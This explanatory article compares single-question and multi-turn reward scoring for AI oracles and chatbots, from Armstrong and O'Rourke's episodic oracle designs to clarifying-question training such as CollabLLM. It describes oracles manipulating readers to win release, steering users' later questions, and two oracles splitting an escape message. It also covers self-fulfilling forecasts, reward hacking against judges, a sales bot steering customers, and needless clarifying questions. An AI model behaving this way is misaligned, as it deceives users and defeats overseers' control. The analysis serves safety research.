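# Capability costs of scoring AI answers one question at a time

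## What it means to score an oracle one question at a time

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as one way to control a system more intelligent than its makers. An oracle can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a skilled oracle might, for example, feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers that subtly change the world until someone releases it. A chatbot that can only reply also fits the definition, so experiments on chatbots are relevant to oracle design.

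One safeguard is to train the oracle with single-question scoring, which the literature calls myopic or episodic. The score for each answer depends only on that answer, so the oracle gets no reward for influencing which questions people ask it later. It also gets no reward for benefits that show up later, such as when a hint lets a student solve the next problem alone. Working out how much usefulness this safeguard sacrifices, and whether a looser rule could safely recover it, requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning.

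### Rewards, horizons and three objectives

In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The policy is a rule that takes the conversation so far and gives a probability to each possible next answer. Rewards usually stop once training ends, but Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a deployed system with a fixed policy acts as if it were still maximising the reward it had in training. Saying that an oracle "gains" from an answer is shorthand for saying that training made answers of that kind more likely.

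A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. A session is a run of turns with one user on one task, such as an afternoon spent fixing a spreadsheet. The horizon is how many future turns or questions the algorithm counts when it credits an answer. A horizon can end abruptly, at the close of a session, or it can fade. A fading horizon uses a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of its full value.

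The reward for the answer at turn t is rₜ, and the last turn of the session is n. Three objectives differ only in which rewards they credit to the answer at turn t. In each case, training raises the expected value of the credited rewards, which is the average over everything users might go on to ask.

| Objective | Credit for the answer at turn t | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question scoring | rₜ | The answer earns its own reward and nothing else |
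| Sum over a session | rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ | The answer also earns every later reward in the session, at full value |
| Discounted sum | rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | The answer earns a share of all future rewards, and the share shrinks with distance |

Setting γ to 0 turns the third objective into the first. Setting it to 1 and stopping at turn n gives the second.

Scoring an oracle over more than one answer raises the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier answers caused a later good or bad result. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, illustrate it with the game of Go, where a player wins after a long series of moves and someone has to work out which of them won the match. The same problem arises in conversations. Many training methods give a dialogue one score at its end, and *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing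 a user's emotions, explains that a single final reward does not show which turns helped and which did harm. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional-support dialogue, rejects the option of trying several replies at every turn and comparing where each leads, because the number of conversations to simulate grows exponentially with their length. *MICA* also criticizes the usual alternative, a second network that estimates future reward, because errors in its estimates can accumulate over long horizons. Scoring one question at a time avoids these problems, so it appeals to engineers for reasons other than safety.

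### Why a total score pays for easier questions

Suppose a ministry uses an oracle for economic forecasts and scores each forecast from 0 to 1 for closeness to the truth. The numbers are invented. If the oracle gives its best forecast today, that forecast has an expected score of 0.8, and the ministry will then ask ten hard questions about the labour market, on which the oracle averages 0.5. If the oracle exaggerates slightly, the forecast has an expected score of 0.7, but the ministry will be alarmed and ask ten routine questions about prices instead, on which the oracle averages 0.9.

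If the oracle's reward is its total accuracy, the best forecast scores 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.8 points and the exaggerated one scores 0.7 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.7, so training will favour the exaggeration. This is steering, which means giving an answer because of how it changes the user's later questions, beliefs or ratings, to the system's advantage. The system doesn't have to plan this. The training algorithm credits each answer with the points that follow it, so if exaggerated forecasts happen to precede easy questions during training, they become more common. An online explainer, *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, mentions the same route to a high score and a more drastic one, in which the oracle makes the world simpler and so easier to predict.

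Single-question scoring compares 0.8 with 0.7, and the best forecast wins. The oracle still earns rewards on the ten later questions, but none of that reward counts toward today's answer.

Causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues use, show why. In this case, one arrow runs from today's answer to the ministry's next question, and another runs from that question to the next reward. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could raise its expected reward by influencing that thing, which requires a path of arrows from its answer, through the thing, to a reward that counts. Single-question scoring removes the next reward from the objective, so the agent has no control incentive over the next question, even though its forecast still affects what the ministry asks. Everitt and colleagues list the absence of long-term planning as a safety advantage of question-answering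 systems. That advantage lasts only as long as trainers don't add up rewards across questions, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require episodic reward for one of their oracle designs.

The argument covers only later questions. If an oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and investors trust it enough, the prediction may bankrupt the company and so come true. The answer then affects its own reward by changing the world, all within a single question. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) finds that a standard question-answering system has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world in this way, and shortening the horizon to one answer does not change that.

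### What the short horizon leaves unpaid

Now suppose a user asks a legal chatbot, "How long do I have to appeal?" without saying whether the case is civil or criminal. The deadline depends on which it is. If the chatbot guesses, it is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average, and the user leaves with that answer. If it asks which kind of case it is, that reply scores 0 because it contains no deadline, but the next answer is right 95% of the time. Over the whole session, asking scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Single-question scoring gives the chatbot's question no credit for the later answer, so training produces a chatbot that guesses.

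A discount factor doesn't obviously separate the good case from the bad one. With these invented figures, asking the clarifying question is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.53, while the ministry's oracle would gain from exaggerating at any γ above 0.2 if the questions went on indefinitely.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found something like the chatbot's penalty in practice, though it uses "oracle" more loosely, for a chatbot that people consult on subjective personal questions. The paper fine-tuned models to give fewer verdicts. The new models asked more clarifying questions and earned lower reward scores, because such replies are less "immediately helpful". The paper then showed pairs of replies to 200 crowdworkers, who favored the original models' replies when asked for their immediate preference but chose the new models' replies when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.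 Nobody checked whether the crowdworkers did reason better afterwards, so the second result is only their prediction. Still, it suggests that part of the penalty comes from what the judge is told to look for, and that a different instruction might remove some of it without a longer horizon.

Another way to reward clarifying questions is to score each reply by what happens a turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulates one further exchange with the user, and annotators then judge the clarifying question by whether the final answer fits the meaning they had in mind. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the system doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

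Leike and colleagues had described the general trade-off in a 2018 research agenda from DeepMind. They proposed reward modelling, in which people judge outcomes and the algorithm works out which actions led to them. They also considered myopic reinforcement learning, which maximises only the present reward. They expected it to be somewhat safer, since several kinds of unwanted behaviour bring a reward only after many steps, but it leaves the human to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which actions lead to a good outcome. They mention two algorithms, TAMER and COACH, that learn from a person's feedback on individual actions. Someone who cannot do a backflip could use either one to teach an agent to do it, but would have to recognise which movements produce a backflip and reward those.

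Leike and colleagues argue that this short-sighted approach limits the agent's performance to what the human can recognise as progress, and makes the human responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Elsewhere in the agenda, they praise the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game. A trainer scoring moves one at a time would presumably have marked it down. They give no measurements to support their argument, and they think the approach might suffice for tasks where people can assign credit fairly easily, or might serve as a component of more capable training schemes.

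### Choosing the unit

Scoring one question at a time is a choice. A trainer could instead score a whole session, or everything that happens to a user over months of use.

AI answers are still usually scored one reply at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements for training language models, includes conversations of several turns, but its annotators give a preference only for the last reply. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods still rely heavily on judgements of individual responses, and that even training against a written set of principles generally assesses outputs in isolation.

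Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, scored whole conversations as well as single replies. They trained a sales chatbot against a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. Each reply earned a small reward for its style and length and for not repeating itself. The whole conversation also received a single score, based on whether the customer bought and whether the chatbot had kept to the regulations, and this score counted undiscounted toward every reply's reward. The chatbot made a sale in 24.44% of simulated conversations. A version trained on single turns made a sale in 21.64%, slightly less than the 22.23% of the model before any reinforcement learning, and its compliance score fell from 66.72 to 60.09. The scoring may not account for all of that loss, because the single-turn version also had no practice in long conversations.

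The same experiment shows the risk, because its session-level reward doesn't measure whether the customer needed the product. The paper counts the chatbot's skill at "steering user intent toward conversion" as a success. A reply here earns credit by changing what the customer wants, and single-question scoring removes that source of credit.

Scoring a larger unit, such as a whole conversation, doesn't fix a faulty judge either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model first on single replies and then on whole simulated conversations, where the reward was the mean score of the replies. Reward hacking occurred both times, meaning the model got high reward through behaviour the designer would reject on understanding it. The reward kept climbing while performance on a separate test, MindEval, rose and then fell. One of the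 tricks was to put several questions in one reply. So a scorer that looks at single replies can reward questions too much as well as too little, and averaging its scores over a conversation still rewarded the trick.

The widest unit is a user's whole history, and some effects are visible only there. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise, which ratings of single replies would have missed. They also describe what happened when online platforms changed the goal of their recommender systems, which choose what users see, from clicks to long-term value. Platforms mostly measured that value by whether users stayed, and Denton and colleagues argue that this often failed to address problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. Measuring well-being directly would be better, but it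 is slow. Diary studies and panels that follow people over time are hard to scale up, and AI is only one of many influences on a person's life, so it is difficult to trace a decline in skill or in friendships to a model.

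## The strict rule: Armstrong and O'Rourke's episodic oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the narrowest scoring unit, a single answer. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it more reward than any honest answer. Single-question scoring can't rule out such an answer, so each of their two designs adds another restriction. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, and the low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list.

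### Reward for answers nobody reads

If operators switched an oracle off before anyone read its answer and never rewarded it, it would have no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to be right. The counterfactual oracle solves this by using a random draw to decide whether each answer is read or scored. Suppose someone asks what a company's share price will be in three months, and the oracle gives a number. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the number. Occasionally the draw results in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, and nobody ever sees the number. Instead, an automated system waits three months, looks up the price from a source that the operators chose in advance, and scores the answer.

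The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value. I is 1 if the draw hid the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 is off by 5 either way and loses 25 points. An answer of 10 loses nothing half the time and 100 points the other half, so it loses 50 on average.

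Multiplying by I means that only the hidden cases affect the oracle's expected reward. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In those cases, a false prediction of bankruptcy can't frighten investors into making it true, so it scores badly. A message that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns the oracle no reward, because its episode is over before they read it. This depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the automated scorer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke state as a condition.

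A user can also ask many questions at once, for a reward of I × (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)). Adding up rewards across questions gave the ministry's oracle an incentive to steer. It doesn't here, because the user chooses all the questions before the oracle answers any of them, and a single draw determines whether all the answers are hidden or none are.

### The error that remains

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so the prediction can be wrong when someone does. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions.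 Its error fell to zero on those, but not on the predictions people read.

One company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published no prediction. The trained oracle predicts 6, people read this, and the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Every company's actual profit is likewise 30% higher than its published prediction. If users ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error is about 19, so a typical prediction is off by a little over 4. More training won't reduce this error, because the oracle already predicts correctly what it was trained to predict, which is the profit a company would make if no prediction were published.

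An oracle scored on its published predictions would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction is perfectly accurate, and publishing it raises the company's profit by 75%. Some questions have several self-confirming answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Predictions of 10% and 90% would both come true, so the oracle's choice between them would determine her startup's chance of success.

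Heitzig still rejects the counterfactual question as a solution. The question assumes that nobody reads the answer, which is false once the founder has read it. If her success depends on what people believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead, set by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves the oracle nothing to choose. In simple cases, one end of the range is the value to expect if the oracle gives no information, and the other is the self-confirming value that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company above, the range would be roughly 6 to 10.5. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) keeps the counterfactual question but adds a second copy of the AI, which judges whether showing people the answer might do harm.

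How much any of this matters depends on the question. Tomorrow's rainfall is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

### A short list of answers

People read every answer from the low-bandwidth oracle, but it can choose only from a list that its operators believe to be safe. If the operators think a dangerous message would need at least a certain length, they can allow only shorter answers. At the extreme, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

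The reward can depend on anything that happens between the question and the end of the episode. If the question is which of 11 shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives a reward of 1 for naming the best share, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst. Because people act on the answer, this oracle can still make a prediction come true. The list of shares only limits which predictions it can make. They therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

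Armstrong and O'Rourke call it "crucial" that this oracle's reward be episodic. An oracle that added up rewards over many questions might accept poor scores on a series of harmless-looking answers if together they formed a message that got it released. The operators' list wouldn't prevent this, because the operators checked each answer separately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers. An answer takes ten bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, but the operators trust only five-bit messages, of which there are 32. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Whether that is safe depends on when they can check the first half.

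Suppose an engineer is looking for one faulty part among 1,024, stored in 32 racks of 32. One oracle names the rack and another names the position within it. If the engineer can test a whole rack, she does so, rewards the first oracle and shuts it down before asking for the position. The first oracle then does best by naming the right rack. If she can't test a rack, she needs both answers before she can check either, so both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when she combines the answers. Each can therefore supply half of a dangerous message and collect more after their release than a correct answer would have earned. Checking each oracle's 32 possible answers separately doesn't rule this out, because the answers can be combined in 1,024 ways.

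A single oracle whose reward covers both questions creates much the same problem. The sizes are only illustrative, since ten bits seem too few to persuade anyone, but Armstrong and O'Rourke expect operators to be unsure how long a message must be to be dangerous.

### What the rule costs in use

A low-bandwidth oracle that forecasts the coming week must wait a week for its reward, so its operators get at most 52 such answers a year. The counterfactual oracle is much quicker because, unless the draw hides the answer, its episode ends at once and the operators can start another oracle with a new question.

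sandfort, who entered a contest that Armstrong ran for questions to ask these oracles, suggested combining the designs. Each oracle gives a short answer and earns reward only if the draw hides it, and the operators stop the whole series at the first hidden answer. Nobody has to score the other answers, so there is no waiting. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the operators would receive a full series of ten about 90% of the time. Two oracles would also gain nothing by splitting a dangerous message between them, since an oracle earns reward only when its half stays hidden.

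Someone or something also has to check the answers. For the counterfactual oracle, the check must be automatic, as Armstrong had to remind people entering the contest. The operators must also make sure there is an outcome to check against. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is informative only if they would test the treatment whenever the draw hides the answer.

The counterfactual oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from hidden answers. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored examples. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call this training expensive and time-consuming, and point out that it misses chances to learn from the other answers. They also doubt that users would put up with it. Someone who doesn't get an answer they need will probably ask again in different words.

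The design fails if users can ask again. If they turn to a second oracle whenever the draw hides the first one's answer, the first oracle does best by forecasting a world in which they read the second's answer. In a forum discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a commenter suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will stay hidden too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world, full of frustrated users. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, the chance of three hidden answers in a row is one in a million. Armstrong preferred to hide answers less often and forbid asking again, but hiding them less often slows learning further.

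Even strict discipline within one organisation might not be enough. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. If one company hides its forecast, the other's is still public, so each oracle predicts a world that the other has influenced, and the two can settle on a self-confirming forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't hide real answers. The oracle chooses its answer using a model of the world in which users always see a blank screen, but the actual users see the answer. It never observes how people react to a blank screen, so it has to estimate this. Holtman suggests it could do so from occasions when people got answers to unrelated questions.

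### Which kinds of help survive

The strict rule still allows forecasts, choices from a list and batches of questions. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good ways to use the two designs, and the announcement, *Contest*, describes how each could help a funder choose which of a million AI safety projects to support. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team. The funder supports that team and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if the team it named has done better a year later. To use the counterfactual oracle, the funder asks which team would most consistently outperform the others, and commits to supporting two random teams if the answer stays hidden.

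The strict rule also allows long answers if a machine can check them. Giammona proposed asking the counterfactual oracle for a mathematical proof in a format that a computer can verify. Nobody has to read the proof to check it, and reading it doesn't change whether it's valid. Another entrant proposed having the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period, and scoring its predictions by their similarity to the real posts. That could produce explanations and arguments, though only ones that people would have written anyway. A third suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that the user would want to send back from a week later. The same entrant warned that chaining such messages to reach further ahead could be dangerous, because a hostile AI that took over in the world where the answers stayed hidden could write the messages that the oracle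 was predicting.

Episodic oracles mostly can't hold a dialogue. The announcement concedes that users can't have long discussions to clarify terms. When the legal chatbot asks whether a case is civil or criminal, there is no true value to score that question against, and the episode ends before the user replies. A user who knows about the ambiguity can ask for both deadlines in one batch. But ten such yes-or-no uncertainties would take 1,024 versions of the question, and many users won't know that the distinction matters. Users can still follow up by taking one answer to a fresh oracle, but no oracle is rewarded for giving an answer that improves the next question.

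Teaching is even harder. A hint helps only if the student reads it, but the counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Extending its episode to the date of the exam wouldn't change that. The low-bandwidth oracle could teach a little, since its reward can depend on what people do with its answer. A teacher could write 32 hints, let the oracle choose one, and reward it if the student solved the next problem. But the teacher would have to write every hint, and the oracle would have an incentive to control the student. Only the list of hints would limit what it could do.

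### Assuming a short-sighted oracle

Both designs need an oracle that maximises reward only within its current episode. A commenter under *Oracle paper* asked what would happen if the counterfactual oracle answered every question with the same escape message. However often the draw hid the message, someone would eventually read it, and the oracle could then give itself the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so what happens afterwards doesn't affect the episodic reward the oracle maximises.

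The commenter then asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", and suggested that the design might protect people from some dangerous oracles but would not hinder many others at all. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make that goal episodic, and they can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training.

That is a good answer for the oracle in the paper, which by definition maximises the reward it is given. It's less convincing for a trained network because, as Rubi and Johannes note, training may produce short-sightedness by default, but nobody could guarantee it or test for it.

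Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to produce this lack of interest through training. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after people read its predictions feeds back into the same training run. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, that such predictors are rare to begin with, and that training doesn't reward them. From this they prove that training is unlikely to produce one, assuming that it doesn't favour dangerous predictors by accident. They give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it. They also specify how the training data must separate facts from people's claims, but don't supply an algorithm that does it.

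## Clarifying questions: the CollabLLM experiments

Unlike episodic oracles, ordinary chatbots can hold a dialogue, but they seldom ask what a user means. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a test by removing information from 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article". Without instructions to ask questions, GPT-5.4 responded to 10.8% of the vaguest requests with a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%.

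Other tests give higher rates. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of questions that no longer made clear what they referred to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave AI agents a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models don't always ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where a model has to work out which piece its partner is describing, GPT-5 asked in 16.7% of turns with images and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%.

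*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much agents lose by not knowing what the user wants. When an instruction left out the goal, agents succeeded 12.5% of the time. If every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, the figure would have been about 36.6%. The same five models asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the harnesses tested (the software that connects a model to its tools) and in 26.6% under the fourth, so training isn't the only influence on how often models ask.

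In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that most of the ten older models they tested could label ambiguous questions as ambiguous, often 60% to 80% of the time, yet nearly always answered them directly. They attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. That is plausible, but a survey of commercial models can't test it because the models differ in too many other ways. A better test would train the same model several times and change only how much of the later conversation counts toward the reward.

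### Crediting a reply with what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, ran a test of this kind. Their method scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow and scoring the whole of it. They call the result a multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m) = E[R(h + m + f)]

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation before it, and f is the conversation after it, of at most w turns. R is the score for the whole conversation, and E is the average over the ways it might continue. In practice, Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over three simulated continuations for each reply.

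The score has three parts:

R = S − min(λ × T, 1) + J

S is success at the task, such as the share of tests that a program passes. T is the length of the conversation in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and λ sets the penalty for each token. J is a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for interactivity. That model's instructions limit the top rating to an assistant that, among other things, asks all the relevant questions.

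GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and has a hidden goal, such as getting the assistant to reproduce a finished article. Its instructions are to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and end the conversation once it is satisfied. Wu and colleagues used the rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to favor replies that led to better conversations.

This is a session-level reward with a short horizon. The assistant gets one score for the whole conversation, so it can't raise its total just by attracting more questions, as the ministry's oracle did by collecting points on ten later questions. It does get credit for asking a question whose answer improves the final document.

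### Changing only the window

The most informative experiment uses document editing. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model with windows of one, two and three future turns, and another with w = 0, where the conversation is scored as soon as the reply appears. Competing replies share the same history, so at w = 0 their scores can differ only because of the replies themselves, which makes this single-question scoring. All the versions use the same formula for R.

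The versions with a future window wrote documents closer to the target article, used fewer tokens and earned higher interactivity ratings than the version with w = 0. They also did better than versions trained on a judge's immediate rating of helpfulness or on immediate task success alone. Widening the window generally improved results further, but each extra turn requires more simulation, so Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 for their main experiments.

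The improvement in interactivity is weak evidence that the longer horizon helps, because the reward includes a similar rating. The closer match to the target article is better evidence. Although it comes from a single task with one small model and a simulated user, it shows a disadvantage of single-question scoring that other differences in training can't easily explain.

One coding example shows where the capability loss comes from. A simulated user asks for a function that uses a standard language-processing library to tokenize a text file, or split it into words. The untrained model immediately writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. The user later corrects some of this, but the final program still fails. CollabLLM, the trained model, first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how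 the function should handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. The helpfulness judge rated the complete function higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, since the function was wrong and the questions contained no function. Under the full formula with w = 0, the questions scored slightly higher, but only because they were shorter and more engaging. With windows of two or three turns, the questions scored much higher, because by then the user had answered them and the assistant had written a correct program.

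*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* includes a related comparison. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three models in two ways to choose among the same clarifying questions. One way used an existing reward model trained on over 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The other checked whether the answer after the user's clarification was the one the user wanted. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, which measure how well the final answers match those that different users expected.

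| Model | Before this training | Single-turn reward model | Score based on the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The longer view scores higher each time, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, the second method also has access to the correct answers, which the reward model lacks, so some of the gap may come from better information rather than a longer horizon. The document-editing experiment avoids this problem because every window uses the same target article.

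### Gains over a prompted model

In their headline results, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the same Llama model prompted to ask questions and be proactive. The prompted model's code passed 11.0% of tests on average, while the two main versions of CollabLLM scored 13.0% and 14.0%. On 200 difficult mathematics problems, the prompted model solved 12.5% and the best version of CollabLLM solved 16.5%, or eight more problems. Another version solved only 13.0%.

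Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using it finished 10.4% sooner than those with the base model and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted one. One participant liked being made to "think of things you never thought of". Another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

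These results don't measure the cost of single-question scoring, because neither comparison model had extra training on these tasks with a single-turn reward. The gains therefore combine the effect of the longer horizon with the effect of the extra training itself. The user study still shows that habits learned from a simulator can help real people.

The training also made CollabLLM ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues trained a version on coding and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. The base model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, and CollabLLM on 52.8%. But on the clear questions, where the right choice is to answer, the base model answered 90.4% of the time and CollabLLM 72.3%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

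Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are unclear. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, CollabLLM chooses correctly more often than the base model only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. About 22% of questions in Abg-CoQA are ambiguous, and at that rate CollabLLM would choose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 74% for the base model. But Zhang and colleagues judged that over half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, though a request can lack information without being ambiguous in the Abg-CoQA sense.

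### What the window lets the assistant influence

A two-turn window gives the assistant a control incentive over the user's next two messages, since those messages affect its score. In document editing, the score compares the result with a fixed article, so changing what the user wants doesn't raise the score. Yang and colleagues trained a sales chatbot whose reward depended on whether the customer bought, so it could increase its reward by changing what the customer wanted.

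For coding and mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens subtract 0.5. The simulated user can end the conversation when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help. Since most of CollabLLM's answers to these tasks were wrong, the length penalty might also favour replies that persuade the user to stop early. Wu and colleagues didn't test for this, so their experiments measure the usefulness gained from a longer horizon but not any loss of safety.

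The simulator also makes the problem easier than it would be with real users. A person writing a story may have no finished version in mind, and an assistant could change what they want to write. If the reward came from the person's rating, that influence could raise the assistant's reward.

### Rewarding the question itself

A rater who knew that appeal deadlines differ between civil and criminal cases could give the legal chatbot's question a high score immediately. The rater might first simulate a conversation to judge how useful the question would be. As long as the user's actual reply didn't affect the score, the chatbot would have no incentive to control that reply.

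*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) shows that rewarding the decision to ask a clarifying question can work much better than rewarding only the final answer. Li, Wu and Meng trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. One version earned reward only for its final answer, and that reward was credited to the whole conversation. Other versions also earned a decision bonus, an information bonus, or both. The decision bonus rewarded asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous and penalised missed or needless clarifying questions. The information bonus measured how much the user's reply helped a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer.

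| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With information bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With decision bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

A session-level reward alone barely taught the model to ask clarifying questions. The model never asked any before this stage of training, and an algorithm can't reinforce questions that the model doesn't ask. In CollabLLM, the interactivity rating may have helped with this problem because it rewards questions directly.

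The decision bonus depends only on whether the user's question is ambiguous and whether the model asks a clarifying question. Li and colleagues added it at the end of the conversation, but a trainer could give it right after the model's first response and stay within single-question scoring. It requires someone to label each user question as ambiguous or clear, and it doesn't measure whether the model's clarifying question is good. The information bonus measures that, but it depends on the user's reply.

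Zhang and colleagues tested how much it helps to also reward a clarifying question for the quality of the later answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with a reward that combined the missing information a question drew from a simulated user with the expected quality of that answer. On the vaguest requests, the untrained model's answers scored 0.38 for covering what the user wanted, and those of the model trained with the full reward scored 0.67. Training with only the information part of the reward raised the score to 0.60, which is about three quarters of the full improvement. On requests that left out only the user's aim, it produced three fifths of the improvement.

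Zhang and colleagues' immediate reward still requires seeing the user's next message, because it depends on what the user reveals. Such a reward could also teach a system to ask for personal information it doesn't need. They mention this risk, and their reward counts only details from the original request. With the full method, the model asked questions on about 90% of vague requests and only 5.2% of complete ones, so asking more about unclear requests need not mean asking much more about clear ones. Only instructing the model to ask did much worse, producing questions on 47.2% of the vaguest requests and 42.8% of complete ones.

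Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, came closest to rewarding the question alone. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions a user about a software bug before a separate agent tries to fix it. A judge checked whether CLARITI's questions were redundant or generic, whether the user could answer them, and whether they sought the kinds of information that matter most. The reward did not depend on what happened after CLARITI asked its questions.

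The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the check on whether users could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, only 2 points above the rate with no questions.

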